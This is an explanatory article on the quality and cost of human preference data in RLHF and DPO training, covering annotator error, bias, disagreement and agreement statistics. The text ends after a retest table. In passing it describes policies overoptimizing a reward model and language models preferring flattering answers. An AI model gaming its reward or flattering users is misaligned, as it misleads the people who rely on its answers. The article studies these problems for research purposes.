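# The quality and cost of human preference data in alignment training

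## What human preference data is and how it trains a model

Human preference data consists of recorded judgments about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Developers use it to train language models for qualities that no program can check, such as clarity, tact or the pace of a story. Each judgment is called a *preference label*, and the person who gives it is an *annotator*. The best-known method for training on these labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

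A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. At that stage it is as likely to continue a question as to answer it, and "post-training" turns it into an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook last revised in November 2026, divides post-training into imitation of good example answers, fine-tuning on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable result, such as mathematics. Training on checkable tasks has taken a growing share of computing power since late 2024, but developers still rely on preferences for tasks without a checkable result, such as writing a condolence letter.

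Comparisons are attractive because people who could not write a good answer can often tell which of two is better. But annotators make mistakes, and they disagree. Developers therefore need to know how often labels are wrong and why, how to tell a careful annotator from a careless one, how errors affect the finished model, and whether anyone can catch the errors early or repair them later. They also need to know how many human labels to collect, how often to renew them, what they cost, and how far AI feedback (labels from a language model) can replace them.

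### One record from start to finish

The chip maker NVIDIA publishes some of the largest recent sets of human preference labels, and its *HelpSteer 3* page shows a few full records. One starts with a request for a JavaScript program that reverses the order of the words in a line of text, reverses the letters within each word, and then inserts "the first letter of each word" between each pair of letters.

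Two language models each wrote an answer. Given the input "good day", the program in answer A prints "yyayd ddododg". The program in answer B prints "yad doog", because it reverses the input correctly but never inserts the extra letters. Answer B also includes a long explanation of its code.

Three annotators compared answers A and B on a scale from −3 (A is much better) to 3 (B is much better). They gave scores of −1, −3 and −2, each with a sentence or two of reasons, and the stored overall score is −2. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA calculates the overall score. NVIDIA collects three to five scores per pair and keeps the three that agree most. If any two of those differ by more than two points, it discards the pair. Otherwise, it averages the three and rounds to a whole number.

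Before training, NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3* reduces the record further, to a prompt, a "chosen" answer and a "rejected" answer. Any negative score makes A the chosen answer and any positive score makes it B, so a −1 and a −3 have the same effect. The code also discards the annotators' reasons. "Chosen" means only that an answer was preferred to the other one, and both can be wrong, as both answers in this example are on one reading of the prompt.

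### From labels to scores

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number, the score r. The labels contain no scores for it to copy, only comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects the two:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If A scores 1 point higher, the probability that an annotator prefers A is 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.731, or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding ten points to every score leaves them unchanged, and a score of 4.2 means nothing by itself.

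Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. For each label, the loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below. Training on the label raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's, with a strength equal to one minus the probability the reward model gave that label. That strength is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second.

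The loss changes the reward model most when a label contradicts its scores, so one wrong label can outweigh many correct ones. Suppose the model correctly scores A four points above B. A label that prefers A produces a gradient of only about 0.02 on the score gap, because the scores already match the label. A label that wrongly prefers B produces a gradient of about 0.98 in the opposite direction, more than fifty times as large.

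### From scores to a policy

The *policy* is the language model that developers are fine-tuning. In RLHF, the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The cycle repeats with new answers. Annotators take no part in this loop, so their labels affect the policy only through the reward model.

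Left alone, this procedure would chase the score wherever it led. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

maximise: average r(x, y) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

Here x is a prompt and y is an answer. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far two probability distributions differ. In this case it is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of each answer's current probability divided by its probability at the start. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes drift from the starting model. With β at 0.1, an answer that is now 100 times as probable as at the start has its score lowered by 0.1 × log 100, or about 0.46 points.

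*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty on drifting from the starting model. First, a reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on, and a policy that drifts too far will produce answers unlike them. Second, the penalty preserves variety, since without it the policy may settle on one high-scoring answer to each prompt. When the score keeps rising while real quality falls, researchers call this *overoptimization*.

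The same paper introduced a way to do without the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) begins from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact best solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In words, the best policy π* takes the starting model's probability for each answer, π_ref, and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the score. Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to one. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But one can turn the equation around and express the score through the policy:

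r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)])

The loss has the same form as before, except that the shift in the policy's probability for each answer replaces the score. Training makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, and it has the strongest effect on pairs that the policy still has in the wrong order. With β at 0.1, a 73% predicted preference requires the chosen answer to gain on the rejected one by a factor of about 22,000, which is only about 5% per token over an answer of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words).

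DPO is much simpler to run than RLHF, but in its basic form it uses a fixed set of labelled answers, while RLHF keeps scoring new ones. DPO also has no separate reward model that a developer could inspect before using it to train the policy.

### Forms of label, and who gives them

Most training code wants a chosen and a rejected answer, but annotators do not always supply their judgments in that form.

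| Form of label | What the annotator records | What usually reaches training |
|---|---|---|
| Binary choice | A or B | The pair |
| Graded scale | Which answer is better, and by how much | The pair, usually without the strength |
| Rating | A score for one answer, such as 4 out of 5 | Pairs of higher- and lower-rated answers, or the ratings themselves |
| Thumbs up or down | Approval or disapproval of one answer | The single mark, using methods designed for it |

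Small choices in the design of a rating scale, such as whether to allow ties, change the data. Arena, a public site where people compare models, lets them declare a tie. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, and NVIDIA's annotators also have to pick a side. On these scales, an annotator who sees no difference between two responses must still choose one. Averaging ratings can still produce a tie if one annotator slightly prefers response A and another slightly prefers B. Wang and colleagues exclude pairs with an overall score of 0 from reward-model training.

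Ratings suit a different kind of reward model, one that predicts the rating itself. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) notes that the two kinds need data in incompatible formats, which long made them hard to compare fairly.

Annotators range from crowd workers and volunteers to contractors recruited and managed by specialist vendors. For harder material, developers pay for experts. NVIDIA's dataset involved more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, working through the companies Scale AI and Translated. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions, experience as a software engineer for programming questions, and fluency for questions in other languages. They could search the web but not use language models.

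The annotators also worked from long written guidelines, so this kind of label reflects how they applied the rules more than what they personally liked. In one example from NVIDIA's guidelines, a user asks who won the 2024 European football championship. One answer names the right winner but gets the date and city wrong, while the other gets the date and city right but names the wrong winner. The guidelines rank the first answer higher because the user wanted to know the winner.

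Ordinary users also provide labels, without following guidelines, when they choose between two chatbot replies or rate one with a thumbs up or down. According to Lambert, some products use these clicks for training, and others use them only to compare models.

It also matters which model wrote the answers. *On-policy data* means preference labels on answers from the current model or a close relative of it. Reinforcement-learning researchers use the term more strictly, for data from the very latest version of the policy. NVIDIA's pairs came from 17 models popular in August 2024, so they are off-policy for almost any model in training today. Models make different mistakes, so labels on another model's answers may cover faults the new model doesn't have and leave out ones it does. On-policy data also goes out of date as the policy changes. Lambert treats on-policy data as important for RLHF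 but concedes that the need for it "is not well documented".

### Random error, systematic error and disagreement

Researchers use "noise" to mean three different problems, and the JavaScript record contains a likely example of each. NVIDIA collected written comments on each answer as well as the scores.

In one comment on answer A, the annotator says the program lacks the steps for reversing the words and the letters, but the code plainly contains both. If the annotator was tired or skimming, this is *random error*, a mistake unrelated to the content of the answers that could just as easily have affected answer B. Random error averages out across annotators. If each annotator independently picks the worse answer 10% of the time (a *flip rate* of 10%), a majority of three will pick it only 2.8% of the time, and a majority of a larger panel will pick it even less often.

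*Systematic error* favours some feature of answers and does not average out. In two of the three comments on answer B, annotators mark it down for not enforcing a 20-word limit, although the prompt allowed the programmer to assume that no input would exceed it. One record is not enough to show a habit, but if annotators reward such checks even when the prompt doesn't call for them, a thousand more annotators with the same habit will only repeat the mistake, and the reward model will learn that these checks are part of what makes an answer good. In *Preference Data*, Lambert names more familiar cases, including preferences for long answers, certain kinds of formatting and agreement with the user.

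Two annotators disagreed about the phrase "first letter of each word". Answer A inserts the first letter of the word after reversal. One annotator took the prompt to mean the original word and called the code incorrect. The other called it fully correct and remarked that the prompt allows either reading. This is real disagreement rather than carelessness, and it is even more common with tone, humour or politics, where there may be no correct label. Collecting more labels measures the split more precisely but doesn't resolve it.

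Disagreement between annotators and annotator error can look identical in preference data. As *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains, a reward model fits a single score to the preference probabilities of a whole population of annotators. If 73 annotators in 100 sincerely prefer response A and 27 prefer response B, the best-fitting score gap is 1. The gap is also 1 if all 100 think A is better but 27 of them click the wrong button.

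NVIDIA's rule for discarding pairs has the same ambiguity. Wang and colleagues write that a wide spread of scores suggests either an overly subjective task or annotators who missed something important. Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, lists whether disagreement is noise or signal as an open question. Settling it for a particular pair requires something besides the label, such as a written reason, a second label from the same annotator on the same pair, or an answer established in advance.

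## Where wrong and unstable labels come from

Annotators can give bad labels because they skim, misread the rules, cannot judge the subject, or have no real opinion. The cause largely determines whether the error is random, like most lapses of attention, or systematic, like a taste that many annotators share.

### Skimming and fatigue

Annotators often decide before they have finished reading. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 people compared 1,000 pairs of answers on a screen that blurred all the text except the part under the mouse pointer, so the pointer's path showed which words each person had read. People skipped an average of 21.7 words in the answer they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose, mostly towards the end. Annotators can therefore miss a mistake in the last lines of an answer. Lambert describes a related "prefix bias", in which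 the opening of an answer has an outsized effect on the choice.

Skimming did not lower agreement. Annotators who agreed with each other had read 58% of the words, and those who disagreed had read 57%. The labels can still be wrong when annotators agree, because people who all skip the last lines will miss the same mistakes.

The effect of fatigue is harder to isolate. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, their native language. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first of seven batches to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two of the students also gave longer and longer runs of the same label, a sign that they were labeling without paying attention.

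Timing predicted agreement better than anything else the researchers measured. Agreement was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 when the labels were more than a day apart. Labels in the later batches, which coincided with tests and deadlines, were further apart in time. Tiredness may explain part of the decline, but students who label the same tweet within a minute may also be sitting together, which could raise agreement. The evidence for preference labels is even weaker. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that quality fell by 0.08 an hour among annotators making binary choices, but that group had only five people.

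How fast annotators work is a poor guide to how careful they are. The Setswana students went from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9, but agreement did not fall. In the mouse-tracking experiment, people who disagreed read slightly more slowly than people who agreed. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of people checking AI-suggested labels, found no correlation between time spent and accuracy.

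### Unclear instructions and unfamiliar subjects

Even careful annotators can interpret the same criterion differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that to one person "helpful" means informative, to another emotionally supportive, and to a third actionable. Each of them may apply their own meaning consistently, so showing them the same pair twice would not expose the problem.

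Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, asked 33 computer science students to judge the "quality" of answers and deliberately left the word undefined. Each student judged the same material in two formats, rating single answers from 1 to 5 in one and choosing between two answers in the other. The two formats gave the same result (A, B or no preference) 60% of the time and opposite preferences 12% of the time. The pairs that caused strong disagreement also differed between formats, with an overlap of only about 25%. No student repeated the same format, so some of these differences may be ordinary inconsistency over time. The experiment also had no group with precise instructions, so it cannot show how much clearer wording would have helped.

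Detailed rules create their own problems. Fortune's *A.I.'s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it* (2023) describes 43 pages of directions for labelling images, which required workers to label leggings but not tights, and costumes but not armor. In one personal account, *One BIG problem with RLHF/post training*, chriswillsflannery (2025) recalls freelance work with onboarding documents so disorganised that even expert programmers struggled to follow them.

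Even with clear rules, annotators can mislabel answers on subjects they don't know. One prompt in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset asks about an algorithm for finding a "generator", a number whose powers produce every member of a certain group of integers. One answer proposes the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers instead. An annotator who doesn't know number theory could miss the error because the explanation is fluent and names a famous algorithm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists the preference for fluent wrong answers among the common errors in preference data and recommends fact-checking and expert labels.

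In a survey of 160 US data workers, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they were not adequately trained. The Communications Workers of America, a union, and the advocacy group TechEquity conducted the survey for the union's report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The survey did not measure how many of the workers' labels were wrong.

### Length, formatting and flattery

Longer answers win more often than shorter ones in many preference datasets, according to earlier research reviewed in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, offers two explanations. Annotators may be rewarding useful information, which takes up space, or they may prefer longer answers even when the extra length adds nothing. Only the second would be an error by the annotators.

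In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of features such as lists and jargon on preferences from the effect of the qualities that accompany them. Part of their evidence comes from 2,500 labelled pairs in an existing collection. When only one answer used lists or similar structure, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it won 54.4%. These figures do not show whether people liked the lists or something else about those answers. The collection also pools several datasets, some partly machine-made, so the labels do not reflect human taste alone.

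For a more controlled test, the researchers had a language model rewrite answers to be longer, more structured, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, so that each pair differed mainly in one feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, adding a feature made people slightly less likely to prefer the answer (a correlation of −0.12). Structure was an exception. Reward models nearly always chose the structured version, and the human majority disagreed in only about 15% of cases. People seem to like lists, but padding and jargon help little without useful content.

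The evidence on flattery conflicts. People in this experiment chose the flattering version only about half the time. But *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites an analysis of existing human labels by Sharma and colleagues, in which raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. The two results may concern different things. Quiet agreement with a user's opinion is easier to mistake for a good answer than obvious flattery, such as the rewrite in this experiment with the phrase "truly amazing" about how well exercise fits with good health.

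### Pay, deadlines and distress

Annotators often have little reason to take the time that careful labeling requires. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models annotation as a contract in which a developer pays for labels and the annotator decides how much care to take. The developer cannot easily check how careful the annotator was, because many response pairs have no true label and one annotator's effort has little visible effect on the finished model.

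The US workers in the union survey earned a median of $15 an hour. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for time without tasks. More than half of those whose tasks had an estimated completion time said it was often too short for accurate work. Fortune reported pay as low as a dollar an hour in Kenya. Such conditions plausibly cause errors, but neither source compares the labels of well-paid and badly paid annotators, and the survey comes from organisations that campaign for better conditions.

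Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that working conditions could also change which answers annotators prefer. They hypothesize that people under sustained distress, for example after reading many prompts about abuse or self-harm, come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and postpone practical advice, an effect they call *rater state bias*.

Suppose a fraction f of labels comes from annotators in this state, and the state raises their probability of choosing the comforting answer by δ. The overall probability then rises by f × δ. If f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, a pair that would have split 50–50 splits 53–47 in favor of the comforting answer. In the Bradley–Terry model, that is a score gap of 0.12. If the drift penalty β is 0.1, a policy trained to the exact optimum would multiply the odds of the comforting answer by e^(0.12/0.1), or about 3.3.

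Hiring more annotators under the same conditions would not remove this shift. If their judgments are also correlated, they supply less information than the same number of independent annotators would. For example, 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, supply only about as much information as 48 independent annotators.

All these inputs are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk measure no effect. To test their hypothesis, they plan to give models 200 prompts about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety cases, and measure how quickly and strongly each model offers emotional validation. A planned pilot would check whether these measurements are reliable, using three training stages of one open model, Tulu 3. GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for that model's DPO stage, so even a clear result could not show that stressed human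 annotators were the cause. A direct test would follow individual annotators as their exposure to distressing material grows, which requires records that companies keep private. Most existing evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with little from preference work.

### Annotators who ask a chatbot

An annotator in a hurry can paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its choice. Some projects, including NVIDIA's, have forbidden this. Others allow some use of AI. The guidelines for human annotators in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), for example, include passages on using language models and web search. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) studies undeclared use, but how often it happens in preference labelling is uncertain.

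Labels copied from a chatbot can make a dataset look better than it is. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models tend to agree with each other more than people do. Two annotators who consult the same chatbot may therefore appear reliable only because both submitted its opinion.

Labels copied from a chatbot also carry its biases. In controlled pairs tested by Bharadwaj and colleagues, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the flattering answer about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. Newer models may behave differently, but an annotator who copied any of these three would have added a systematic error that human judges did not show.

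### Labels with no preference behind them

Even an attentive and well-paid annotator may have no preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues take this idea from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost random answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether a response reflects a preference at all before deciding how to combine it with others. They sort responses into four types:

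| Type | What lies behind the response | Example: one person's scores for the same reply | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No real preference, only a duty to answer | "Hi there! How can I help you today?": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment formed on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
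| Measurement artifact | Confusion about the task, or careless reading | A reply that only repeats the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps not a settled one | Agreement that no insurrection leader can be a good person: 63 and 85 | 1 | Use it for training |

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. They compared near-identical exchanges that the same person had scored and counted a gap of at least 15 points as inconsistent. Of 683 pairs, 136 (19.9%) were inconsistent. They also used *PluriHarms* (2026), in which 100 US annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, and found that 240 of 673 comparisons between similar prompts (35.7%) were inconsistent.

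Both rates include differences that may be sensible. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies, and only 44 of those also came from the same model. The PluriHarms comparisons used seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that four of them deserved different ratings. On the other three pairs, which they considered equivalent, the ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of comparisons and by more than 30 in 17%. One annotator rated a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 and a reworded version 0.

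An appendix reports a much higher PRISM rate, 54.9%, using the same similarity threshold but a pool of 43,933 pairs. That pool probably includes different replies to the same prompt, which can reasonably get different scores. The paper also reports that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs, and this figure appears to come from the larger pool too.

The researchers based the four-way sorting on the 44 strictest PRISM cases and classified each one by its content. They classed all 18 cases of small talk as non-attitudes because they could see no plausible basis for a preference. They acknowledge that they cannot estimate how common non-attitudes are overall, because they looked only at inconsistent scores. Even the greeting's inconsistent scores may have another explanation, since PRISM participants scored several models' opening replies side by side and may have scored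 a plain greeting differently depending on the other replies.

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistent annotators change the overall verdict. To measure consistency, they compared the spread of each PluriHarms annotator's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, with the spread across random sets of prompts that the same person had rated. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. The researchers report that dropping inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm judgment for 18.6% of prompts. Age, education, income and politics barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so a developer could not use background to screen out these annotators.

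The 18.6% figure needs careful reading. In the detailed results, which simulate votes by five annotators, 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts (about 11%) flip when only the consistent half votes, and 11 flip when only the inconsistent half does. Only the two counts together come close to 18.6%. A flip also does not mean that the new verdict is better. Prompts on one theme can differ greatly in severity, so an annotator who carefully separates mild cases from serious ones may look inconsistent on this measure. Ghafouri and colleagues did not show that filtering improves a reward model, and they call whether it does an open question.

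Neither dataset gives a flip rate for ordinary preference labels, because this analysis used scores for single items. According to the paper, choosing between two concrete answers is sometimes easier, especially when one is clearly better.

### Is disagreement error or information?

When two people disagree, both may be reporting a real preference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets with several annotators per pair of responses. Annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, under a definition of divergence that leaves out pairs with only ties or slight preferences. The researchers examined 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement, more than one of which can apply to the same pair.

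| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
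| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or broken output in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. For example, one prompt asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and people might split because one answer has 356 words and the other has 53. Annotators can therefore favour long answers overall even if many of them prefer short ones.

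Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator error. Even the "errors" in their list of causes are faults in the answers, which some annotators miss or consider less serious. An earlier version of *Diverging Preferences* called this class "Genuine Errors", which is easy to misread as a count of bad labels. But the list has no category for careless clicks. Almost any two answers differ in length or format, so a researcher who later looks for a sensible reason for a disagreement will usually find one, even if the annotator pressed the wrong button.

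*PluriHarms* offers better evidence that disagreement carries information. It reports that models tailored to individual annotators predicted harm ratings significantly better than models built around consensus. Random mistakes could not be predicted from a person's traits and values. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) also distinguishes between systematic variation, which a model can learn, and random variation, which it cannot. On this view, majority voting discards real differences between groups of users.

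Ghafouri and colleagues point to people who contradict themselves. If someone scores the same greeting 10 and then 100, a model tailored to that person has no stable taste to learn. One reply is that unstable choices can still reveal a weak preference, since a person who picks A in 75% of contexts leans towards A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences, but not when people have no preference or when their answers follow the wording of the question.

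Both sides draw on PluriHarms, and their findings are compatible because some of the variation in labels depends on the annotator and some does not. The most useful evidence for any given pair is whether each annotator gives it the same label again. Two people who keep choosing opposite answers probably disagree, although they may be applying different meanings of "helpful". Most preference datasets cannot be used for this test because their annotators rarely see the same answer twice.

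## How annotator quality is measured

Without repeated pairs, developers usually judge an annotator's work by comparing it with someone else's. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of pairs on which two annotators choose the same answer. Developers need further assumptions to estimate from raw agreement how often the labels are right.

### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose that every pair has a better answer and that two annotators each pick it with probability p. If their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

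agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Two annotators who are each right 80% of the time therefore agree on 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%, of pairs. Solving for p gives the accuracy that a given level of agreement implies:

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

Agreement of 63% implies an accuracy of about 75%. (The equation has a second solution, in which both annotators are right only 25% of the time. Developers rule it out by assuming that people do better than chance.)

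The 63% figure comes from an early and influential dataset that Anthropic described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). It is the average agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers on about 320 pairs, and the paper calls it poor. About 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers judged them by how well they wrote to the chatbot instead of selecting them by agreement, guessing that good writers would also be good judges.

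The 75% estimate assumes that the researchers and the crowdworkers are equally accurate. The same 63% agreement would result if the researchers were right 90% of the time and the crowdworkers only 66%.

Shared biases are a bigger problem for inferring accuracy from agreement. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. Two annotators who don't click the link make the same mistake, which raises their agreement. Suppose both are right 80% of the time but their errors have a correlation of 0.5. They then agree on 84% of pairs, and the formula gives an accuracy of 91%. Annotators who make exactly the same mistakes agree on every pair, however inaccurate they are.

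Differences in taste distort the estimate in the other direction. If one careful annotator likes short answers and another likes detail, the formula counts their disagreement as error. Agreement alone therefore sets neither a minimum nor a maximum for accuracy, so a developer needs some outside evidence. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) provides some for plans meant to help people solve math and trivia questions. Reward models often agreed with each other on more than 80% of plans, but preferences did not accurately predict which plans helped, whether the researchers measured help by people's accuracy, speed or both.

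Agreement also depends on the question. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed on 69.0% of pairs when they judged only helpfulness, 66.5% when they judged only safety, and 61.7% when they had to give a single overall preference. Researchers who inspected a tenth of the work approved at least 90% of the separate judgments but less than 80% of the overall ones. Low scores can therefore result from a badly designed task rather than careless workers.

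### Correcting for chance

Two people who flip coins still agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two annotators, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement depends on how often each annotator uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If annotators must choose A or B and pick each half the time, expected agreement is 50%, and kappa is twice the raw agreement minus 1. Raw agreement of 63% then gives a kappa of 0.26, and 68% gives 0.36.

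The correction matters much more when one label is rare. Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *PairPref*, had two annotators check 400 test situations for a benchmark of AI assistants. One question was whether the user's request was natural and answerable, so these were validity checks rather than preference labels. The first annotator accepted 397 of the requests and the second accepted 394, but they never rejected the same one. They agreed on 391 requests, or 97.75%. The calculation is:

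expected agreement = (397/400 × 394/400) + (3/400 × 6/400) = 97.77%

κ = (0.9775 − 0.9777) / (1 − 0.9777) = −0.010

Both figures are correct. The annotators agreed that nearly all the requests were fine, but they showed no sign that they could recognize the same bad ones. On another question, where "yes" and "no" were both common, they agreed 99.25% of the time and kappa was 0.985. Kappa was undefined when both annotators marked all 400 stored preferences as still valid, because expected agreement was 100% and the formula divided zero by zero.

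Ordinary preference labels seldom have this problem if the developer randomizes which answer appears first. It can occur when annotators also mark rare events, such as dangerous answers. To find out whether annotators can spot these events, the developer has to include enough of them in the test.

Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of annotators, and to data in which each person has labeled only some of the items:

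α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Expected disagreement is the disagreement that would result if all the labels were shuffled at random. On a graded scale, a developer can count large gaps more heavily, so that scores of 3 and 2 disagree less than scores of 3 and −3. This makes alphas from different scales hard to compare. Rare labels also lower alpha relative to raw agreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 text-labeling studies, including one on negative campaigning that had a raw agreement of 98.7% but an alpha of 0.869.

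In the mouse-tracking experiment by de Langis and colleagues, three new annotators judged each pair taken from Anthropic's data. The alpha for their preference labels was 0.25. If A and B are equally common labels, that corresponds to about 62.5% agreement between any two annotators, close to Anthropic's 63%.

The new annotators matched the dataset's original label 59% of the time. Anthropic had collected only one label per pair, so nobody can calculate agreement among the original workers. Under the same assumptions as before, an alpha of 0.25 implies that the new annotators were right 75% of the time. Given that accuracy, the 59% match rate implies that the original labels were right about 68% of the time. Both estimates fail if neither answer is better in many of the pairs.

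The same recordings also provide some evidence about individual labels. Annotators reread part of the material in 54% of trials. Rereading was more common among those who agreed, and switching back and forth between the two answers was more common among those who disagreed. These are correlations, and two answers of similar quality could cause both the switching and the disagreement. A developer could still record both behaviors without paying for a second annotator.

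Agreement figures depend on how ties are counted. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which compares AI-generated research ideas, two people gave the same verdict 44% of the time and chose opposite winners 10% of the time. In the other 46% of cases, one of them declared a tie and the other picked a winner. Agreement is therefore 44% if those cases count as disagreement and 90% if they count as agreement.

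Neither kappa nor alpha corrects for shared bias. Two annotators who both favor long answers will score well on either statistic.

### Pairwise choices and ratings

Developers often choose comparisons over ratings because two annotators can rank answers identically but score them differently, with one giving a 3 where the other gives a 4. Testing the two methods fairly requires the same people to judge the same items both ways.

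Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, tested how closely experts agree when judging Chinese paintings. Fifteen experts, five for each type of painting, rated 150 works from 1 to 5 on qualities such as brushwork and composition, and also compared them in pairs. The researchers turned each expert's judgments into a ranking and measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). W was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings.

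The experts made 45,900 comparisons but only 3,750 ratings, and the larger number alone could have made the comparison-based rankings more stable. Zhao and colleagues equalized the number of judgments and report that comparisons kept their advantage. They still needed ratings to set the scale, because comparisons can show that one painting is better than another but not whether either is good.

The evidence on text is less favorable to comparisons. De Langis and colleagues cite an earlier review that found comparisons more reliable, but also note that Dsouza and Kovatchev found the two formats about equally reliable. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers rated 900 responses from AI assistants, and the alpha between each person's score and the average of the others was 0.320. That is higher than the 0.25 for preference labels in the reading study, but the figures are not comparable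 because the tasks differ and an average is usually easier to match than one other person's opinion.

### Asking the same person twice

*Self-consistency* is how often annotators give the same label when they see the same pairs again later. It avoids the problem of differing tastes because it compares each annotator only with themselves.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports one such retest. Participants had compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal memories and one without. Ten of them returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons with their earlier choices hidden.

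| First judgment | Same answer preferred again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

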